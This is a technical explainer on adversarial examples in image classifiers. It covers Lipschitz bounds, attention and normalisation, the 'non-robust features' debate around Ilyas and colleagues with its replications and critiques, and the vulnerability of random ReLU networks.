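Searching for the steep region doesn't reliably find it. The slope is constant within each linear region of a ReLU network, so it doesn't show which direction leads to a steeper region. Scaman and Virmaux used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts worse points to escape local maxima. On their ten-layer network with two inputs, it found a slope of 5.77, a third of what the grid search found and less than the steepest slope at the data points. They therefore suspected that their lower bound of 108 for the MNIST network, also from annealing, was too low.

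### Attention has no global constant

A product bound requires a finite constant for every layer, but the dot-product self-attention in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant. A self-attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, which may represent words or image patches. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between them. If the other tokens are large, a small change to one token has a large effect on its dot products and therefore on the weights. Because the layer is averaging large tokens, the change in weights then has a large effect on the output.

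In the simplest case, each token is a single number and all the learned weights are 1. Suppose the tokens are 0, $c$ and $-c$. The layer weights all three equally when computing the output for the token at 0, so that output is 0. If this token changes slightly, its output changes $(1+2c^2)/3$ times as much. This factor is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$, and it grows without limit as $c$ increases.

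*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) therefore classes this kind of attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues name attention as the exception among standard layers. In practice, inputs are bounded because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a language model has a finite vocabulary. A transformer can so have a finite Lipschitz constant on the inputs it receives, but any bound on that constant has to include a bound on the size of the vectors that reach each attention layer.

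### Normalisation can make the constant grow with depth

Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, which makes deep networks easier to train. Batch normalisation rescales each feature separately, using its values across a batch of examples. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, studied a simplified version. The input is a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature, and each layer multiplies it by a weight matrix and then scales every column to length 1. They proved that, for any depth, some weight matrices with a spectral norm of exactly 1 give the network a Lipschitz constant at least exponential in the depth. This holds without activation functions, and they also extended the result to ReLU.

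A batch of two examples with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the weight matrix in every layer is a rotation by 30 degrees, which mixes the two columns. If the columns are parallel, they stay parallel through every layer. If there is a small angle between them, the rotation subtracts part of one column from the other. This cancels much of what they have in common, and the normalisation then scales what is left back up to length 1. Each layer therefore exactly doubles the tangent of the angle.

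In this example, two inputs are a millionth apart. The columns of the first are parallel, and those of the second are at an angle of a millionth of a radian. After 20 layers, the columns of the first are still parallel, but those of the second are about 46 degrees apart. The two outputs differ by at least 0.55, so the network has multiplied the difference by more than 500,000, although the product of the weights' spectral norms is 1. Each normalisation step looks mild on its own, since the shorter column is about 0.37 long before rescaling.

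The matrix with parallel columns is rank-deficient, because its columns do not span all the available directions. The other matrix has full rank, but only barely. A perturbation that adds a missing direction can grow from layer to layer, whereas one that stays within the existing directions leaves the matrix rank-deficient at every layer. Soleymani and colleagues call this rank separation and show that it can change a decision. With a suitable linear classifier on top, the clean input has a margin that does not shrink with depth, yet an exponentially small perturbation is enough to cause an error. The explosion is therefore not just an effect of how the network's scores are scaled.

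In experiments with two-feature networks, the distance between specially constructed pairs of inputs grew exponentially with depth, but for random nearby pairs both the median and the 95th percentile of the growth stayed almost flat. This confirms that the exponential growth is a worst case, which random sampling would have missed.

They then tested whether ordinary image classifiers react more strongly to noise that adds new directions. Treated as matrices of pixel values, the images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 are close to low-rank, with most of their energy in a few singular components. The researchers used a pretrained ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks for the other two datasets, all with batch normalisation. They added noise to individual pixels, whole rows or whole columns, and compared it with noise of the same energy that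 changed only the image's singular values and so added no new directions. In all three datasets, the noise that added directions reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much more. In one example, the network still classified a handwritten 5 correctly after noise within the existing directions made it look more like an 8, but misclassified it after barely visible pixel noise.

These results fit the prediction but are weaker evidence than the theorem. The matrix is a batch of examples in the theorem but a single image in the experiments, so "rank" refers to two different things. Trained networks also normally replace the batch statistics with fixed averages after training, so each normalisation layer becomes a fixed linear rescaling that cannot respond to the input as the proof requires. And comparing types of noise in a network with batch normalisation cannot show that the normalisation is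 responsible, since pixel noise might do more damage in any network. Soleymani and colleagues cite earlier experiments that linked batch normalisation to adversarial vulnerability, and their theorem may explain that link.

### From a large bound to a vulnerable network

A large upper bound means only that nobody has proved the network stable. It does not show that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues noted when they published their figures for AlexNet. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2019) later compared such bounds with the networks' sensitivity on actual images. For the convolutional part of AlexNet, the product bound was 2,510, while the local constants at 500 images were at most about 1.6. For GoogLeNet, the product bound was nearly $10^{13}$, while the largest ratio of output change to input change over a million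 pairs of images was 0.05. Pairs of different photographs are a poor test of worst-case sensitivity, because they are far apart and the steepest slopes occur only over tiny distances, but we can still infer almost nothing about GoogLeNet's behavior from a bound of $10^{13}$.

Even a correct Lipschitz constant can make a classifier seem much less robust than it is. Suppose a classifier has one input $x$ and two scores, $F_1=1000x+1$ and $F_2=1000x$. Its Lipschitz constant is $1000\sqrt2$, or about 1,414, and its margin is 1, so the margin formula guarantees a radius of only 0.0005. But the first score always exceeds the second by 1, so no change to the input can alter the decision. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee avoids this problem because it uses the slope of the difference between the two scores, which is zero here.

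Small upper bounds are more informative than large ones because, together with the margin, they prove stability. The product bound is useful for this when designers constrain each layer during training, since the product is 1 if every layer has a constant of 1. For networks trained in the ordinary way, evidence of high sensitivity has to come from input changes that someone has found. The ResNet-56 that lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07 is steep near that image, however loose any upper bound on its constant is.

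## Non-robust features: why accuracy can require high sensitivity

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training produces steep slopes in a network because they improve its accuracy. On their account, ordinary images contain faint but predictive patterns, as the comparison with gain requires, and training rewards a network for using them.

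### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho.$$

It then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still points the right way after an attacker has changed every input in the most misleading way that the budget allows:

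$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$. Standard training minimises a loss that depends only on the first quantity, so it does not favour robust features. The loss in adversarial training depends on the second quantity.

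For linear features the second quantity has a simple form, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out. Let $f(x)=a^\top x/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{s}.$$

Here $\|a\|_*$ is the size of the gradient measured in the dual of the attacker's norm, which is the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the absolute entries for an ℓ∞ attack. The fraction is therefore the feature's Lipschitz constant. A linear feature is non-robust when the attacker's budget times this constant exceeds the feature's correlation with the label.

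### A weak, clean signal with a weight of 40

Suppose a classifier receives two measurements, each with independent Gaussian noise. The first, $x_1$, averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, $x_2$, averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ in the same two classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The signal in $x_2$ is ten times weaker, but its noise is twenty times weaker.

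For two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the most accurate classifier weights the measurements by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the noise is independent, each measurement's weight is its mean divided by its variance. The weights are $1/1=1$ for $x_1$ and $0.1/0.0025=40$ for $x_2$, so the classifier predicts the sign of $x_1+40x_2$.

In the positive class, this score has mean $1+4=5$ and variance $1+40^2\times0.0025=5$, so it is above zero with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)=98.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ of the time.

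If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the worst change for an input from the positive class lowers both by 0.2, and the score falls by $0.2\times41=8.2$. The average score drops from 5 to $-3.2$, and accuracy drops to $\Phi(-3.2/\sqrt5)=7.6\%$. If the classifier uses only $x_1$, the average falls only from 1 to 0.8, and accuracy is 78.8%.

| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 | Worst-case gain divided by average score |
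|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 10 |
| 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 7.6% | 8.2 |

The weight of 40 works like the gain of a controller. The classifier has to amplify $x_2$ because its signal is small, and it can do so because the noise is small too. If the noise in $x_2$ had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the best weight would be 10. The noise level that determines the weight does not include the attacker's change, but the classifier multiplies that change by 40 too. The last column divides out the units of the score, so scaling alone does not explain the difference.

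By the definitions, $x_2$ is more useful than $x_1$ because its correlation with the label is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for $x_1$. Under attack, the correlation falls to 0.57 for $x_1$ and to $-0.89$ for $x_2$.

In a real image, many pixels together can act like $x_2$, even though no single pixel does. For example, 400 independent measurements might each have a mean of $\pm0.1$ and a standard deviation of 1. One measurement alone gives the right class only 54% of the time, but the average of all 400 has a mean of $\pm0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as $x_2$. A weight of 40 on the average is a weight of only 0.1 on each measurement, so the output isn't very sensitive to any one of them, but an ℓ∞ attacker can still change it a lot by shifting all 400 at once.

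Goh found something similar in CIFAR-10. He split pictures of trucks and frogs into their principal directions, and none was both useful and non-robust. The directions with fine detail were less robust but also less useful. He could still build useful, non-robust features by combining directions in either of two ways. One adds up many non-robust directions, an idea from Tsipras and colleagues, who used it to argue that robustness can reduce accuracy. The other mixes a robust, useful direction with a non-robust, useless one.

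### The data's metric and the attacker's

The two-measurement example involves two metrics, or ways of measuring distance. In the attacker's metric, a change of 0.2 in $x_1$ is as large as a change of 0.2 in $x_2$. The data's metric is the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, which is measured in units of noise. In this metric, the change in $x_1$ is 0.2 standard deviations and the change in $x_2$ is 4, which is the whole distance between the two classes.

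Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between these metrics, in a setting where the learner fits a Gaussian distribution to each class. The learner's loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly the fitted distributions explain the data. An attacker who pays a price $C$ for the size of the change can raise the loss by an amount proportional to

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d,$$

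where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the noise equal in all directions and the two metrics agree. In the example with $C=800$, $x_1$ contributes 0.0025 to the formula and $x_2$ contributes 3. Splitting the same total variance equally between the measurements would bring the sum down to 0.01, about 300 times less.

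The formula contains $\Sigma$ but not $\mu$, so by this formula a direction with little noise is vulnerable whether or not it carries information about the label. The classifier does depend on $\mu$, because its weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ are zero for any independent measurement with the same mean in both classes.

Their second theorem describes adversarial training in this setting. The learner still finds the true means, but it replaces the true covariance with

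$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. At zero the formula gives back $\Sigma$. As $1/\lambda$ increases, the identity matrix, which stands for the attacker's metric, takes up a growing share of the blend.

With $1/\lambda=0.01$, the variance assigned to $x_2$ rises from 0.0025 to 0.016, the weight on $x_2$ falls from 40 to about 6, and clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 93.9%. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, the two measurements get nearly equal weights, and clean accuracy falls to 86.4%. The learner in effect treats $x_2$ as noisier than it is, much as an engineer would lower the gain on a sensor that someone might tamper with. These figures only illustrate the formula. The theorem holds for small budgets and a slightly simplified attacker, and the simplification becomes exact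 only in high dimensions.

In a third theorem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for the least favourable means, adversarial training brings the gradient closer to the direction of the line between the two class means. In the example, the standard classifier's gradient, $(1,40)$, makes an angle of 83 degrees with this line, so a step along the gradient hardly looks like a move from one class to the other. With $1/\lambda=0.1$ the angle is 40 degrees. They offer this improved alignment as a reason why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

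Adversarial training does not have to reduce accuracy in every such problem. On one dataset, standard training finds an accurate but non-robust boundary even though another boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The high gain there comes from the training method and is not needed for the task.

### Rebuilding a dataset from robust features

To test their account on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used a robust network as a filter. A network's representation layer, the last layer before its scores, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the network computes the scores from those numbers alone.

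1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that its representation layer should contain mostly robust features.
2. For each training image, they took a different training image at random and altered it by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until the network's representation of it was close to that of the first image.
3. They gave the altered image the label of the first image.

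The random starting image has no connection with the label, so any feature that the robust network ignores should be useless for predicting the label in the new "robustified" dataset. They then trained new networks on this dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the dataset using a standard network instead of the robust one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
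|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control network remained as vulnerable as usual, so rebuilding the images does not by itself produce robustness. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) concludes that no ingredient of standard training, such as batch normalisation or the ResNet design, makes a network vulnerable on every dataset.

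The robustness is much weaker than adversarial training gives, and later tests found even less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the procedure and measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 2.0% for standard training on robustified images at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

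One possible explanation for this gap is that the filter did not remove all the non-robust features, since Crawford and colleagues report finding some in the robustified images. Another is that the model and its training contribute to vulnerability along with the data, as Li and colleagues conclude. Ilyas and colleagues had traced part of the gap to the network partly adapting to the look of the rebuilt images. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise instead of photographs, robust accuracy at the smaller budget was 62.5% on rebuilt test images and 48.3% on ordinary ones. The experiment is good evidence that the data affect vulnerability, but weak evidence that a clean enough dataset would remove it.

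### Learning the right answers from wrong labels

The second experiment keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a target class, chosen either at random, which sometimes matches the true class, or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one. They then ran a 100-step gradient attack on a standard network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigned the image to the target class, and they stored the attacked image with the target as its label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "frog", although its only frog features are in an invisible perturbation.

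They trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on unmodified test images with the correct labels. They repeated this with Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect", and raised the budget to 3 because its images are larger.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
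| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test set keeps those proportions. The networks could not have learned that answer from the label frequencies, since neither kind of relabelling makes "dog" the most common training label. Still, the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

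In the example with two measurements, a classifier can learn the true task from wrong labels. Suppose the attacker raises both measurements by 0.2 for every input from the negative class, and these inputs are labelled positive. For the positive class, the attacker lowers both measurements by 0.2, and the inputs are labelled negative. Among the inputs now labelled positive, $x_1$ averages $-0.8$, which still has the sign of the negative class, but $x_2$ averages $+0.1$, which has the sign of the positive class. A classifier fitted to this data has weights of $-0.8$ on $x_1$ and 40 on $x_2$, and it classifies 93.1% of unmodified inputs correctly.

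The result depends on $x_2$ being informative. Suppose $x_2$ had the same small noise but the same mean in both classes, and the original classifier gave it a weight of 40 by mistake. The attack would exploit that mistake, a new classifier would learn it from the attacked data, and its accuracy on the real task would be 42%, worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues' main argument is that if the perturbations exploited only one network's flaws, another network trained on them could not learn to classify real images.

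A further control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues also built the deterministic dataset by attacking a robust network instead of a standard one. A new network trained on this version scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to associate the visible content of the pictures with the wrong labels. The network trained on attacks against a standard network scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

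Other researchers have reproduced the effect, although often in a weaker form. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reran the deterministic version as a baseline for attacks that use no useful feature. A new network trained on those attacks learned nothing about the true labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reran both versions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applied the random version to five sets of medical images, including PathMNIST, which has nine tissue types.

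| Experiment | Data and attack | Random targets | Deterministic targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Nakkiran | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | not run | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | not run | 23.7% |
| Springer and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Mouton and colleagues | PathMNIST, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 59.2% | not run |

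All these results are well above chance, but the deterministic figures range from 22% to 44% on the same images. This may be partly because nobody can tune the training properly, since a validation set drawn from the relabelled data counts the wrong answers as correct. The reruns also weaken Engstrom and colleagues' further claim that standard networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's network for the ℓ2 attack scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones, but his network for the ℓ∞ attack scored 23.7% and 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible content than on the non-robust features.

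### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example for one network often fools another trained separately. Both networks may have learned the same faint patterns from similar data, which would explain this more easily than accidental flaws unique to each network.

Ilyas and colleagues predicted that attacks on a ResNet-50 would transfer more often to architectures that more readily learn its non-robust features. To measure how readily different architectures learn these features, they built the deterministic dataset from attacks on the ResNet, trained five architectures on it, and compared their test accuracy. Architectures with higher test accuracy also had higher transfer rates. Five architectures are a small sample, but Nakkiran's experiment adds an extreme case. His specially built attacks almost never transferred, and a network trained on them reached less than 3% accuracy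 on the true labels. Engstrom and colleagues report that this result lies close to the same trend line.

### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

With random targets, the new network could still be learning from robust features. An attack within a small budget cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can push the feature slightly towards the target class. In the example with two measurements, the robust feature $x_1$ has no correlation with a randomly chosen label before the attack. The attacker then moves $x_1$ by 0.2 in the direction of the label on every input, so $x_1$ averages 0.2 in that direction, and a classifier can learn from this shift.

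Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten linear features, whose robustness he could verify by calculation. He then trained a linear model on the relabelled data using only these features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set, more than twice chance. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since nonlinear robust features could leak more. Goh compared his result with an accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the one for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leakage is a larger share of the total accuracy than his comparison implies.

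The deterministic dataset does not have this problem. There $x_1$ starts with an average of $-1$, which points to the wrong class, and the attack raises it only to $-0.8$, so a classifier that relies on it does worse on the true labels. Goh's linear model scored 6.81% on this dataset, below the 10% expected from guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on the deterministic dataset. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed it for this purpose. The 43.7%, or the 22% to 33% in the reruns, is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leakage may account for part of their results.

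### Flaws in the definition

Goh's other comment is that the definition also covers features whose sensitivity serves no purpose. Suppose a third measurement, $x_3$, has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the class. The combination $x_1+100x_3$ still correlates with the label because of $x_1$, and an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change to $x_3$. By the definition, it is a useful, non-robust feature, although dropping $x_3$ would make it more accurate and more robust. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, arguing that every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense.

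This matters because the comparison with gain requires features whose sensitivity improves accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition admits contaminated features, but argue that their experiment rules them out. If networks depended on combinations like $x_1+100x_3$, where only $x_1$ carries information about the label, the attack would change $x_3$ and leave $x_1$ nearly unchanged. A network trained on the deterministic dataset would then learn to associate $x_1$ with the wrong label and would fail on the real test set. The trained networks succeed on that test set, so at least some of their sensitivity lies along directions that carry real information. Goh accepts that the experiment distinguishes the two kinds of feature, but notes that no existing definition does.

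Another objection, from Eric Wallace in the same discussion, is that the second network merely copies the first. A network trained on another network's labels can become accurate without any special kind of feature. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. It can still learn to use the features the first one uses, which is their own explanation of the effect. But those features would help on real images only if they predicted the label there.

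### Features that only supervised training uses

Li and colleagues asked whether something that helps only one kind of training should count as a feature. They compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that don't: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise. They applied each method to the two kinds of rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations. They scored each method by its accuracy relative to its own accuracy on natural images, and took the lowest of the four scores.

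Images rebuilt from robust features scored 0.791, and images rebuilt from non-robust features scored 0.307. In the original experiments, which used only supervised learning, the two kinds gave almost equal clean accuracies of 85.4% and 87.7%. Attacks transferred well between different architectures with supervised training, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one training method, and compare them to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training data to trigger a chosen label.

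The comparison with backdoors goes too far, because a planted trigger is absent from natural images. Non-robust patterns must be present in them, since a network trained only on those patterns classifies natural images far better than chance. The low scores also have a simpler explanation. In the rebuilt images, everything a person can see comes from a randomly chosen picture and is unrelated to the label. Training a network to fill in patches or remove noise encourages it to learn that visible content, and only training on labels encourages it to amplify a faint pattern instead. If so, the finding fits the comparison with gain rather well, since high gain should appear only where it helps meet the training objective. The amount of sensitivity would then depend on the objective as well as on the images.

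### Faint patterns inside visible ones

A non-robust feature might be an artefact of the dataset, such as a trace of the camera that took most of the frog pictures. It might also be a small part of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer and colleagues call the second kind entangled with robust features. To test for entanglement, they took networks trained on relabelled data, which should have learned only non-robust features, and measured their accuracy on robustified images, which should contain only robust features. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, accuracy should not exceed chance.

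With random targets, the networks scored between 21% and 23% on robustified CIFAR-10 images. With deterministic targets, which rule out leakage as an explanation, they scored between 11% and 14%, where guessing gives 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored between 22% and 24% with deterministic targets, compared with about 11% for guessing. Springer and colleagues regard any result above chance with deterministic targets as proof of entanglement. This holds only if robustified images contain no non-robust features, and Crawford and colleagues have since reported that they do contain some. Those remaining features could explain why the CIFAR-10 scores were a few points above chance.

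Springer and colleagues' results on transfer are stronger. When they rebuilt test images with one standard network, another standard network classified 58% of them correctly. When they rebuilt the images with a network that had slight adversarial training (an ℓ2 budget of 1/16), that figure rose to 80%. Separately trained networks therefore share their slightly robust features more than their most fragile ones. Similarly, attacks aimed at a particular wrong class almost never worked on other networks when computed with a standard network, but worked far more often when computed with the slightly robust one. The features that different networks share, and that make attacks transfer, seem to be less brittle than Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

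### Useful on average, on familiar images

Usefulness is defined as an average over one data distribution, so a useful feature can still mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that point to the wrong class on those images.

The average itself can change when the images change. Mouton and colleagues also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on the five sets of medical images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST. On test images with blur, noise, altered contrast or compression, it raised accuracy on four of the five datasets, by 8 to 33 points. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on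 OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

A weight of 40 on $x_2$ is right only while the noise in $x_2$ stays small, and blur or compression changes fine detail like $x_2$. The medical results are consistent with this explanation, but they do not show that the features are the cause, because adversarial training changes more about a network than which features it uses. Mouton and colleagues also point out that they did not train the standard networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

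## Sensitivity that does not come from useful features

A weight of 40 on a faint measurement can improve accuracy enough to justify the sensitivity it adds. But a network might also be steep in directions that carry no information about the label, and the comparison with gain cannot explain attacks that use those directions. Untrained networks are the clearest case, and they are vulnerable largely because they have many inputs.

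### How small changes add up over many inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear score with many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples. A perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most ε can change a score $w^\top x$ by up to $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and every extra input adds a term to this sum. They called this "accidental steganography", because the score responds to the signal that aligns with the weights, even if other signals in the image are much larger.

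The effect is large even when a score is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with random weights of mean zero and variance 1/3,072. This is a usual scale at the start of training because it keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through a layer. The weights' absolute values average 0.0144 and add up to about 44, so an attack with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move the score by 1.39. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the score is typically only about 0.5 from zero. The attack can therefore reverse the score's sign for more than 99% of random choices of weights, even though those weights have nothing to do with images.

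A larger image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many. The typical score is still 0.5, but the same budget now moves it by 9.7, seven times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the typical weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, so vulnerability grows only as $\sqrt d$. They proved this for the gradients of most common feedforward architectures at initialisation, and the choice of architecture made almost no difference.

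In their experiments, the growth with $d$ persisted after both standard and adversarial training and vanished only as they increased the regularisation strength. They attribute this growth to the classifiers rather than the images. Neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution photograph are strongly correlated, so extra pixels should, if anything, make classification easier.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. They suggest that away from the training data a network may fall back on gradients like those it started with, in which case this sensitivity would be left over from initialisation. But when they kept training after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy rose by a few more points while the gradients grew considerably and robustness fell sharply, as the comparison with gain predicts.

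A useful feature, such as the average of 400 noisy measurements in the previous section, can be vulnerable to the same kind of addition. A network with random weights has no useful features to amplify, so its sensitivity must have another source.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In high dimensions, a weight vector $w$ of length 1 in a random direction is almost perpendicular to an input $x$ of length $\sqrt d$. Their dot product $w^\top x$ is therefore typically about 1, whereas it would be $\sqrt d$ if they were aligned. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_2$, is also about 1, so an attacker has to change the input by only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length, or 1.8% for CIFAR-10. For an image with a root mean square pixel value of 0.5, this is an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the same limit that Ilyas and colleagues used.

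Several groups have proved that random neural networks behave similarly. These networks haven't learned correct answers, so the theorems count any small change to the input that reverses the sign of the output. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved this for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, with inputs from any distribution. Earlier proofs had assumed data so evenly spread that every classifier would be vulnerable, which can't be right for photographs if people classify them robustly. In Daniely and Schacham's result, the vulnerability comes from the network, and a robust classifier for the same data may well exist.

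*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the condition on shrinking layers for networks with one hidden layer, and showed that the attacker needs only one step along the gradient. For ReLU, the attacker doesn't need the gradient at each input, because a single direction computed from the weights works for nearly all inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other activation functions, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* studies the same question for convolutional networks.

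The most general theorem for fully connected ReLU networks comes from Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. It makes these assumptions:

- The network $f$ has $d$ inputs, a fixed number of hidden layers, one output and no biases.
- All weights are independent and Gaussian, with a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to their layer.
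- The narrowest layer, counting the input, has a width of at least $c_1(\log d_{\max})^{c_2}\log(1/p)$, where $d_{\max}$ is the width of the widest layer and $p$ is the permitted probability of failure.

Then for any fixed input $x\ne0$, with probability at least $1-p$, a step $\eta\nabla f(x)$ along the gradient reverses the sign of the output, and its relative size is at most

$$\frac{\|\eta\nabla f(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\le c_3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{d}}.$$

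The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend only on the depth. The proof shows that the gradient is not too small at $x$ and hardly changes over a fairly large ball around $x$. Within that ball the network is nearly a random linear function, so it has adversarial examples for the same reason as the vector $w$.

The theorem is asymptotic in $d$ and gives no useful number for a real network. In the proof, the power of the logarithm is 240 for each hidden layer, so the width condition strictly covers only networks far too wide to build. Bubeck and colleagues did find the same effect in experiments on deeper random networks. But Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the depth grows polynomially with $d$, the output of a random ReLU network is essentially constant, which rules out adversarial examples.

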